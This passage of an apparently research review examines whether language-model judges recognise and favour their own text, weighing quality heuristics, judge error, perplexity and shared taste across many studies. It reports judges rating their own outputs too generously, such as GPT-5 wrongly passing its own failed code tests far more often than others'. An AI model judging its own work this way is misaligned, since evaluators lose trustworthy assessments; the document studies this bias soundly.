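| Judge (Arena Elo) | Pairwise, in user's message | Individual, in user's message | Pairwise, as own earlier turns | Individual, as own earlier turn |
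|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B (1402) | 0.784 | 0.514 | 0.719 | 0.517 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (1448) | 0.750 | 0.514 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (1447) | 0.722 | 0.615 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (1211) | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.568 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1453) | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.691 | 0.524 |
| GPT 4.1 (1413) | 0.530 | 0.601 | 0.524 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (1418) | 0.515 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.497 |
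| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (1360) | 0.440 | 0.459 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Average of all judges tested | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.598 | 0.516 |

Showing the judge one text instead of two made the largest difference. Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best judges in the pairwise format but close to guessing in the individual one. St. Amand and colleagues suggest this is because a pair gives the judge twice as much text and lets it compare the two styles directly. But GPT 4.1 did better with single texts, and Opus 4.1 did well in both formats, so the ranking of models by self-recognition depends on the format.

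Presenting the text as the model's own earlier turn did not help on average. The two pairwise averages in the table are almost identical, though they come from different sets of judges, and the median raw accuracy was lower with the earlier-turn presentation. In the pairwise format, this presentation improved the results of both Claude models in the table but worsened those of Qwen and Llama. When judges saw a single text presented this way, all their estimates were within 0.05 of chance.

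The kind of task also mattered, but its effect was less consistent. Qwen 3.0 80B identified about 95% of its own summaries in the paired format. Most of the judges that used step-by-step reasoning did best on the safety questions, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored below chance on them. GPT-OSS 120B refused to answer most of the safety questions. It recognised its responses to these questions much better in the individual format than in the paired format, which may mean that it was recognising refusals.

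These differences partly reconcile the earlier papers. Bai and colleagues found almost no recognition, but they used single texts, and the average judge in the newer data is also barely above chance on those. The contrast between Laine and colleagues and *Self-Recognition in Language Models* needs another explanation, since models saw texts side by side in both. The tasks differed, but so did the other authors, who were people in one case and models in the other. St. Amand and colleagues didn't test human text. The length-matched results for Llama 3 8B suggest that it matters a great deal whether the other author is a person or a model, at least for a small model. So do the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, in which Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones.

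### The quality heuristic

A model that uses the quality heuristic labels whichever text looks better as its own. It can score well on recognition without any information about its own style.

A model can appear to recognise its own text when it is only picking the better answer. Suppose a strong, a middling and a weak model all agree on which answers are better, and each picks the better one when asked which it wrote. The strong model's answer beats the middling one's on 70% of questions and the weak one's on 90%, so its average accuracy is 80%. The middling model's answer beats the weak one's on 75%, so the middling model scores (30 + 75) / 2 = 52.5% and the weak model scores (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5%. An experimenter who tested only the strong model would report impressive self-recognition, but the average accuracy of all three is exactly 50%, and the strong model would do no better than chance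 against a rival of equal quality.

The data from St. Amand and colleagues show the same pattern. They fitted a straight line,

accuracy = a + b × (judge's Elo − author's Elo),

with one slope b for all judges and a separate starting level a for each judge on each kind of task. In the main pairwise format, with both texts in the user's message, accuracy rose by 0.15 for every 100 points of Elo. Starting from the average level of 0.60, the line predicts an accuracy of 0.75 against an author 100 points weaker and 0.45 against one 100 points stronger. The judges did in fact fall below chance against much stronger authors and approach 100% against much weaker ones.

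This slope is close to what the pure heuristic would give. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of human votes between the two. A judge that had the same preferences as those voters and always identified the better answer as its own would therefore gain about 0.14 in accuracy. The match is rough because the voters were judging answers to different prompts.

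The slope was 0.06 for single texts in the user's message, and most of the difference from 0.15 comes from the scoring. A judge's accuracy on its own texts cannot depend on who wrote the other texts, so only half of the score can change with the author's strength. That alone would cut the slope to about 0.075. Across the four recognition set-ups, the Elo gap explained 23% to 34% of the variation (R²) in a judge's accuracy on a given kind of task. So judges used the heuristic in the individual format too, but most of the variation had other causes.

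St. Amand and colleagues also asked 18 of the judges which answer was of higher quality, in almost the same words as the recognition question. In the pairwise format, judges that claimed their own text more often also tended to prefer it more often. The R² between the two rates was 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the task type. With single texts it was 0.04 to 0.75, partly because scores that all lie near 0.5 leave little variation to correlate.

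The causal hypothesis, that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it, would not explain why weaker judges score below chance, though it could also explain a high correlation. A judge that recognises its text should pick it whatever the other text is, and one that doesn't should score 50%. A score of 30% means that something leads the judge to choose the other text, most likely its quality. This argument is weaker for the best judges, because their text is rarely compared with a stronger model's. For them, recognition and the heuristic of picking the better text predict much the same answers.

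### What remains when the authors are equally strong

The starting level a is the accuracy the line predicts when judge and author have the same Elo. If judges relied only on a standard of quality that they shared with human voters, a should be 0.5. In the main pairwise format, a was above 0.5 for 21 of 23 judges, all except Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (Qwen 2.5 7B is excluded because it has no Arena rating). For 17 of those 21, the whole 95% confidence interval was above 0.5. With single texts in the user's message, a was above 0.5 for 19 of the 23 judges, though usually not by much.

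The estimate of 0.643 for Llama 3.1 8B is less reliable than some of the others. The model fell well below chance on several kinds of task. Its Elo is 1211 and the next-weakest rated model has 1293, so the estimate extends the fitted line beyond any comparison Llama made. The fit also assumes that Llama responds to quality as strongly as the other judges do. A judge that chose at random would score 0.50, but if the other authors averaged 170 points above it, the fit would give it a starting level of 0.50 + 0.15 × 1.7 = 0.755. A weak judge's high starting level may therefore only mean that it is bad at telling which answer is better. The estimate for Qwen 3.0 80B is more reliable because several other models have ratings close to its own.

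A more direct check is to keep only the pairs in which judge and author are within 20 Elo points of each other. Qwen 3.0 80B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B still did well in the pairwise format, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT 4.1 were among the best with single texts. But each judge has few such pairs, and many of them match models from the same developer, whose texts may be unusually easy or hard to tell apart. St. Amand and colleagues treat these results as preliminary. They also note that they did not control for the length or correctness of the answers, and that the confidence intervals around the starting levels are too narrow because the same authors appear in many judges' comparisons.

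Equal Elo also doesn't mean that the judge finds the two answers equally good, because the rating reflects what people like on average. A judge that likes its own style slightly more than people do, and claims to have written whichever answer it prefers, would score above 0.5 at equal Elo without recognising anything. Its self-preference would then create the appearance of self-recognition, which is the reverse of the causal hypothesis. The starting levels cannot distinguish such a preference from knowledge of authorship. Fine-tuning and steering experiments are better suited to separating the two because they change a model's claims of authorship directly.

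### Signs of recognition that models do not report

Bai and colleagues conclude from their results that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, since a model can favour text for being its own only if it recognises the text as its own. They assume that a model will report whatever recognition it has, but measurements of what happens inside models suggest that models do not always do so.

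G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five chat models their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of their next-token predictions. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible tokens. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo-3 32B showed almost no such difference. When asked, models could also identify whether someone else had written the start of their reply, but they used a different internal mechanism. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can use a model's internal activations to separate its summaries from human ones, even when the summaries are very short.

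A judge could therefore respond differently to its own text and still answer the authorship question badly. It is less clear whether this response counts as recognition, because G. and Lindsey trace part of the drop in entropy to the high probability the model assigns to the text, and another author's text could be just as probable.

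## How much self-preference is left after controls for quality and judge error

If judges favour their own text only as much as its quality warrants, there is no bias for self-recognition to explain. The raw rate at which a judge picks its own answer includes both cases where that answer was better and cases where it wasn't. To separate them, experimenters need to know how often the judge's answer was better and how accurately the judge compares answers when it wrote neither.

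### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues define a judge's bias as

bias = SP − Acc.

SP is the average probability the judge gives to its own answer when comparing it with a rival's. Acc is the judge's true win rate, the share of questions on which its answer is better by an outside standard. A judge that always chose the better answer with full confidence would have equal SP and Acc, and so zero bias.

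The same quantity can be split by whether the judge deserved to win. Let LSP be the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer when that answer is better, and ILSP the average when it is worse (the letters stand for legitimate and illegitimate self-preference). Then SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP, and subtracting Acc gives

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

The term before the minus sign is undeserved credit the judge gives its own answers, and the term after it is credit the judge fails to give its own answers when they are better.

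Suppose a judge's own answers should win 60% of comparisons. The judge chooses its own answer in 90% of the cases where it should and in 50% of the cases where it shouldn't. It therefore wrongly favours itself in 20% of all comparisons (0.4 × 0.5) and wrongly rejects itself in 6% (0.6 × 0.1). Its bias is the difference, 14 percentage points, which means it chooses itself 74% of the time instead of 60%.

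The total can mislead because the two terms offset each other. If a judge decides by coin toss, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5 and the bias is 0.5 − Acc. That bias is +0.4 if the judge's own answers deserve to win 10% of the time and −0.4 if they deserve to win 90% of the time, even though authorship has no effect on the verdict in either case. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP, the rate of harmful self-preference. But the coin-tossing judge's ILSP of 0.5 also looks like a strong bias unless one checks how the judge treats other models' bad answers.

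### The proxy baseline

Harmful self-preference can occur only on questions where the judge's own answer was the worse one, and these tend to be questions the judge is bad at. A model that cannot solve an equation may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct. It may guess, or choose the solution that sounds more confident. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who could not answer an exam question in writing and is then given the same question as multiple choice.

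Their control, the proxy baseline, measures how often the judge falls for bad answers in general:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Find another model, the proxy, whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference answer.
3. Have the judge compare the proxy's answer with the reference answer, in both orders, and average the probability it gives to the proxy's.
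4. Subtract this from the probability that the judge gave to its own answer against the same reference. If several proxies qualify, use their average.

The mean of these differences estimates how much the judge favours its own bad answers over other models' bad answers. A paired t-test checks whether the mean is above zero.

In the example, the judge chose its own worse answer in 50% of cases. If it also chose the proxy's worse answer in 45% of cases, only 5 percentage points can be due to anything specific to its own text. Of the 0.20 in unearned credit, the judge would then have given 0.18 to any bad answer and 0.02 specifically to its own. The errors behind the 0.18 still make the judge unreliable, but on a leaderboard they would help every weak contestant, not the judge in particular.

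### What the baseline removed

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to the set-ups of four earlier papers, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The tasks included mathematics, programming, exam questions, translation and the news summaries from the 2024 experiment. The table gives some of the results in percent. The third column is the difference between the other two.

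| Judge and task | Own worse answer | Other models' worse answers | Difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, programming (MBPP-Plus) | 25.8 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation (WMT19) | 42.4 | 39.3 | 3.1 | 690 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
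| Llama 3.2 3B, exam questions (MMLU) | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5, news summaries (XSUM) | 50.0 | 69.8 | −19.8 | 173 |

The full results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The difference is significantly above zero in 28 of them and at or below zero in 21.

The best-known figure from the paper is that judge error accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues describe this figure in several ways. In the lay summary, for example, they call it the share of reported instances in which true self-preference is absent, which would contradict the 28 significant results. The results table supports a different description. The percentage fall in the harmful rate, calculated for each combination and then averaged, is 89.6% without the four combinations with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and about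 93.5% when they are included.

An average of this kind is a poor guide to any one judge. When a judge favors other models' bad answers over its own, its harmful self-preference falls by more than 100%, which raises the average. On the exam questions, the fall was 167% for Llama 3.2 3B and 64% for Llama 3.3 70B. Their average is above 100%, even though Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third of its harmful self-preference.

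Counting significant results has a similar weakness, because the strongest models make few mistakes and so leave few cases to test. Qwen2.5 7B had 9.4 points of self-preference left on mathematics but narrowly missed significance with only 29 cases (p = 0.051), while Llama 3.1 8B had just 1.0 point left on programming and reached significance with 107 cases. But if no judge had any real bias, 54 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false positives, so 28 significant results are far too many to be chance.

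The remaining preference is also concentrated in particular judges, mostly the larger ones in these experiments. On the exam questions, all five Qwen2.5 judges kept a significant preference for their own wrong answers. Correcting for the baseline changed which judges looked most biased. On programming, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest rates of harmful self-preference before the correction and the largest difference after it.

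These results leave less self-preference to explain, but they don't show whether self-recognition causes the remainder, because Roytburg and colleagues never measured or varied how well their judges recognised their own text.

### How good are the proxies?

The baseline works only if the proxy's answer is about as bad as the judge's own. The matching requires both answers to lose to the same reference answer, but one could lose narrowly and the other badly. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues compare each judge's overall win rate with the average win rate of its proxies. The two rates are closely correlated (0.85) and roughly equal.

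That is reassuring on average, but less so for the 2024 summaries. The proxies for GPT-4 were Llama 3.1 405B, Hermes 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3, all released well after GPT-4. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when both lost to the reference. GPT-4 would then be right to prefer them, and the difference would be negative even if GPT-4 was somewhat biased towards its own text. The values of about −20 are therefore weak evidence that these judges dislike their own summaries. They do show that a harmful rate near 50%, which looked like favouritism, is no higher than the rate at which these judges chose other losing summaries.

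A proxy can also make a different mistake from the judge. A judge that wrongly believes 17 × 6 is 112 will choose that answer whoever wrote it, but it may reject a proxy's answer of 107, and the difference would count as self-preference under the baseline.

To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so only the reasoning and wording differed. Averaged over mathematics, programming and exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9, each more than three standard errors above zero. The other eight judges were at or below zero. This is probably the paper's best evidence that some judges prefer something about their own text other than the answer.

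In another check, Roytburg and colleagues used only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The estimates became noisier, and only the estimate for Qwen2.5 72B, again 7.9 points, was more than two standard errors above zero. Removing proxies from the judge's own developer made little difference. They describe the three ways of choosing proxies as consistent. The general pattern is similar across the three, but the amount of self-preference left for a given judge depends a good deal on which proxies are used.

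For tasks without an answer key, the baseline also depends on other models' judgments of which answer was worse. Roytburg and colleagues used majority votes by three models for instructions, translation and truthfulness, and GPT-5.2 for the news summaries, with a prompt they had first adjusted on a small human-checked sample. Pairs of the three voting models agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the labelling models was a judge under test, so they could not favour their own text, but they may share other preferences. If all three favour long answers, for instance, a judge that prefers its own concise answer will appear to have made a harmful choice. Roytburg and colleagues recommend using human labels in later work.

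Roytburg and colleagues also argue for judge error using entropy, which here measures how evenly a judge divides its probability between the two answers. On questions that judges had failed, their average entropy in comparisons that included their own answer correlated strongly (0.85) with their average entropy in comparisons that included a proxy's. Roytburg and colleagues infer that a judge's confidence doesn't depend on whether its own text is present. But the correlation shows only that judges that hesitate in one situation tend to hesitate in the other, not which answer they favour. A judge that gives its own answer a probability of 0.7 in one comparison and a proxy's answer 0.3 in the other has the same entropy in both.

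Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict did not reliably remove the remaining self-preference. For Qwen2.5 7B, the difference rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points on mathematics and fell from 10.3 to −4.8 on exam questions. The runs with reasoning also covered many more failed questions, so part of the change may come from the questions rather than the reasoning.

### Comparison with gold judgments

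For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler correction. Its DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judgment) is the difference between the win rate a judge gives its own answers and the win rate a panel of other models gives them.

The reasoning behind it starts from a standard model of choice, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends on the gap between their scores. Let δ be the true quality gap between the judge's answer and the rival's, and b the judge's bias towards its own. The judge then chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose it with probability σ(δ), so

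DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

The DBG score is zero when b is zero, but otherwise it depends on both b and the quality gap δ between the two answers. With b = 0.5 and equally good answers, the score is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. If the judge's answer is much better, with δ = 2, the same bias adds only 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, because the judge would usually have chosen its own answer anyway. DBG scores are therefore comparable between judges only if the quality gaps were similar.

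The panel consisted of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and each dataset supplied 500 items. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, the panel gave Qwen2.5 72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. Relative to the panel, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without the panel, the gap between the two models' scores could suggest that Qwen favored itself.

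Many of the other scores were small. Qwen2.5 32B scored 2.6 points, and QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.6. With 500 items, sampling error alone is about 2 points, so neither score is clearly different from zero. The panel is also imperfect. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%).

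The DBG score corrects for the quality of the answers but not for judge error, which matters most for weak judges. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, and this came from guessing rather than favouritism. A judge that guessed would get the same score if its own answers deserved to win about 8% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and labels that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released, and found that Qwen gave its own losing answers 49.8% and other models' losing answers 50.0%. Some of the decline in DBG scores with model size in *Beyond the Surface* probably also comes from larger models guessing less.

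Chae and colleagues found a similar problem with individual scores. Their ten judges rated their own and one another's selections, and many rated their own higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings of its own selections and of others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Using a statistical model that allowed for such differences in quality, they still found significant self-preference in the average score. It disappeared when they removed two judges that gave inflated ratings and were poor at telling good selections from bad ones. This agrees well with the proxy results, even though the method was quite different and the models were much newer. The effect varied considerably between judges, so some may still favor their own selections even when the average is near zero.

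### Judges that prefer other models' text

One can also control for quality by comparing only answers that are equally good, instead of correcting for quality afterwards. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests from 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which was among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

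Each model then judged its own answers against equally good answers by other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted only firm choices, where the judge chose the same answer both times. They took the share of pairs in which the judge firmly chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline. The baseline was the share in which the judge firmly chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points.

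Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-strongest preference for its own answers, at +22.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own, at −22.9. The other three judges were close to zero, but this means little for Llama 3.2 3B because it almost never chose the same answer in both presentation orders.

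If recognising one's own text generally led to favouring it, the nine negative results would be surprising. Either these judges don't recognise their answers, or recognition affects judges differently, or a stronger influence counteracts it. Taste is a good candidate for that influence because the baseline doesn't remove it, although Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline cancels general preferences for length or style. By their formula, each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge makes a firm choice in 80% of these pairs, the baseline is 40% regardless of which answers it prefers. The baseline therefore corrects only for indecision and position bias. A judge that likes long answers will still get a positive score if it writes long answers and a negative score if it writes short ones.

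The equal-quality pairs are also only roughly equal. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the gap allowed between two answers in an equal-quality pair. In a check on cases chosen to be difficult, three human experts sorted answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues also report results by type of task, but these are hard to reconcile with the totals. Qwen3 235B Thinking scores 12.4 points overall, but 33.6 or more in each of the three categories that make up 86% of the requests.

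Yang and colleagues also had the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these five choices decided the verdict. This reduced the bias of strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average, so the amount of self-preference depends partly on how the question is asked.

Results may also differ in specialised subjects. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of self-preference in medical evaluation, eight models answered 620 questions and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. Because all the judges rank the same answers, the quality of an answer cannot explain why the model that wrote it ranks it higher than the other judges do. Differences in medical knowledge or taste still could, since a model that is wrong about a treatment will probably rank an answer with the same mistake too highly.

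### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

The proxy baseline keeps the judge the same and changes the author of the text. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) instead keeps the text the same and compares its author with another model as judges, on a task where a program can check which model is right.

The requests had simple, checkable conditions, such as writing entirely in capital letters or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft that broke one condition, and a program confirmed that a small edit would fix it without breaking another. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a model from a different family judged the same draft and edit in a new conversation. If models favor their own writing, they should reject more of these good edits when the draft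 is their own.

Models did not reject edits to their own drafts more often than other models did. Across 85 drafts by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). In an earlier trial with 27 drafts by two of these models, the writers and the other models both accepted 84.0% of the edits. When models rejected edits to their own drafts, they nearly always said the edits were flawed, and only one of 39 rejections amounted to preferring the original.

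Self-preference may be larger than the small effect the confidence interval allows, because the comparison depends on how strict the other models were. In all four families, the model that wrote the draft rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits, while the comparison models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. A strict comparison model makes the model that wrote the draft look lenient and could hide some of its defensiveness. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model judge each draft to average out these differences. They say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and many of the differences that remain after the proxy baseline are smaller than that.

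The task also offers little opportunity for self-preference. Whether the author accepts or rejects the edit, nearly all of the resulting text is its own, and the edit concerns a plain condition rather than style or argument. A judge comparing its own complete answer with another model's sees much more of the other model's writing.

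## Predictable text, shared taste or known authorship as the cause

Some judges still favour their own text after controls for quality and judge error, and recognition is only one possible reason. The text may be easy for the judge to predict, it may suit a taste that many models share, or information about its author may affect the score. If predictability is the cause, a judge will favour another model's equally predictable text just as much. If shared taste is the cause, other judges will rate the text as highly as its author does. If authorship is the cause, changing the judge's information about the author should change the score even when the text stays the same.

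### Text the judge finds predictable

The perplexity of a text for a given model is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. Take an answer of three tokens to which a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Another model might give each of these tokens a probability of 0.1, and its perplexity for the same answer would be 10. A text can therefore be predictable to one judge and surprising to another.

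Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for an effect of predictability in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. Eight of the chatbots served as judges. The researchers first measured each judge's bias as how much more often it agreed with voters when they preferred its own answer than when they preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other. This difference, 0.52, was the largest for any judge.

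An unbiased judge could score nearly as high on this measure. If GPT-4's answer is really better in 90% of pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time, then half of the votes against GPT-4 are mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with the voters in 99% of the pairs that GPT-4 won and 50% of those it lost, which gives a "bias" of 0.49. These assumptions are plausible. Two such voters would agree 82% of the time, and people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the actual pairs.

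The perplexity analysis does not depend on this measure. Wataoka and colleagues computed the judge's perplexity on both answers in each pair and sorted the pairs by the difference. They then compared how often the judge and the voters chose the first answer at each level of difference. Most of the six judges in this analysis clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the six chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Since all the judges had lower perplexity on their own answers on average, favouring low perplexity could produce self-preference without any recognition.

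The analysis leaves out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because their perplexity values were not available, so it doesn't cover the judge with the largest bias. Later Llama models also favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, but their self-preference couldn't be measured because the Chatbot Arena data contained no votes on their own answers. One of the smaller judges, oasst-pythia-12b, fits the explanation badly. It favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did and had lower perplexity on its own answers, yet its self-preference was slightly negative.

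Also, nobody changed the perplexity of an answer while keeping everything else the same. Low perplexity may go together with a familiar format or a cautious tone, and the judge may be responding to those. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explains that it can't see physical objects, GPT-3.5 simply gives a list, and GPT-4 prefers its own answer. They suggest that advanced models may reward answers that follow the models' own policies, which would explain the preference by shared standards rather than predictability.

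### Own text at similar predictability

If predictability fully explained self-preference, a judge should show none among texts it finds equally predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with judges that answer yes or no to individual criteria. Twelve models wrote answers and judged one another's. On IFEval, a set of requests with checkable instructions, a criterion might be that the answer contains no commas. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge had to say whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Software determined the correct verdict in both cases.

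The measure is the share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly marks as passed in its own answers, divided by the average of that share over models from other families. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failed tests on LiveCodeBench and 1.9% of other models', for a ratio of about 20. The other judges had ratios between 0.83 and 5.97. On IFEval, only two of the twelve ratios were significantly above 1.

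GPT-5's ratio could be high because a strong model makes subtle mistakes. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other strong models one at a time, using only tests that both models had failed, and still found ratios between 5.5 and 12.3. This controls for differences between the tests, but GPT-5 might still pass its own faulty programs because it repeats the misunderstanding that produced them.

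The perplexity comparison covers only the nine judges with open weights, so it leaves out GPT-5 and the Claude models. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs of all twelve models by perplexity and computed the ratio within each quarter. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench (a collection of medical conversations) and 0.94 on IFEval. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for reliable estimates.

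The LiveCodeBench result suggests that predictability alone doesn't explain the effect, but the matching is loose. A judge's own outputs are one twelfth of the total, so even if all of them fell in the most predictable quarter, they would make up only a third of it, and they could still be the most predictable third. It is also unclear how many judges the figure represents. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 5.97 on LiveCodeBench before any matching, while the other eight averaged 1.27, so one judge may account for much of the excess.

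Length matters too, at least for programs. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs and 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. IFEval showed no such trend. Pombal and colleagues examined length and perplexity separately, so the long outputs may also have been unusually predictable.

Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78), and on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09) the confidence intervals overlapped. They take this as support for the link that Panickssery and colleagues had reported.

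The split is still a correlation, because the experiment did not change which outputs the judges recognised. A judge that thinks a program is correct will tend to pass its tests and, if it uses the quality heuristic, to claim the program as its own. Recognised outputs would then have a high ratio even if authorship had no influence on the verdicts. The two groups may also differ in which judges and problems they contain.

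The figure of 0.72 fits this interpretation, but mistaken claims could also produce it. A judge that only gave a bonus to text it recognised should treat the rest of its text like anyone else's, with a ratio of 1, so a lower ratio suggests that judges disown programs they think are bad. However, the ratio would also fall to 0.72 if judges wrongly claimed about a quarter of other models' programs and gave them the same bonus, because this would raise the denominator. Splitting the other models' outputs in the same way would show how often judges make such claims.

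### A taste that models share

A judge may favour its own text for qualities it would like in any model's text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, had five models choose between a person's description of a product, research paper or film and a description of the same item by one of the five models. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human readers chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, gives these figures and uses the same public data to ask whether each model had an additional preference for its own descriptions.

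For each kind of item, the results form a grid of 25 cells, one for each pairing of writer and chooser. Each cell gives the share of choices in which the model's text beat the human text. In five of the cells, a model judges its own text, and the own-model premium is the mean of those five minus the mean of the other twenty. Each model appears once as writer and once as chooser in the five self-judging cells, so if every chooser picks GPT-4's text more often, or one chooser picks all model text more often, both means rise by the same amount and the premium stays the same.

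The premium was +0.013 for products (0.788 − 0.775), −0.010 for papers, +0.054 for films and +0.019 for all three together. To test whether +0.019 could be chance, Żatuchin computed the premium for all 120 ways of pairing each of the five choosers with a different writer as its "self". Seventeen of them gave a premium at least as large (p = 0.14). In 4 of 15 cases, the model that wrote the text favored it more than the other four choosers did, where chance would give 3.

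An analysis that treats every choice as independent does find a significant pooled premium, about four times its standard error. Żatuchin rejects this analysis because the cells varied about four times as much as random variation in individual choices would produce. For example, in three runs of the same comparison, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries over the human ones 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, and it gave many invalid answers in two of the runs.

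The pooled premium has a one-sided upper bound of about 0.04, so a small preference is possible but a large one is unlikely. The five models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, and newer models may behave differently. Żatuchin declares a business interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The company has a stake in whether models share one taste, but anyone can repeat the calculations with the public data.

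Predictability, like recognition, should have produced a larger premium. A model's own text is usually more predictable to it than other models' text, which should raise the shares in the self-judging cells. Either the five models' descriptions were about equally predictable to all of them, or predictability affects choices less than the Chatbot Arena data suggest.

Żatuchin found a much larger premium, +0.148, in a 2024 experiment by Tan, Sun and colleagues. Models in that experiment answered questions using two passages, one written by a model and one retrieved by a search. But a model's own passage tends to repeat the answer the model would give without it, so the premium may have little to do with style or authorship.

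### When the rivals are other models

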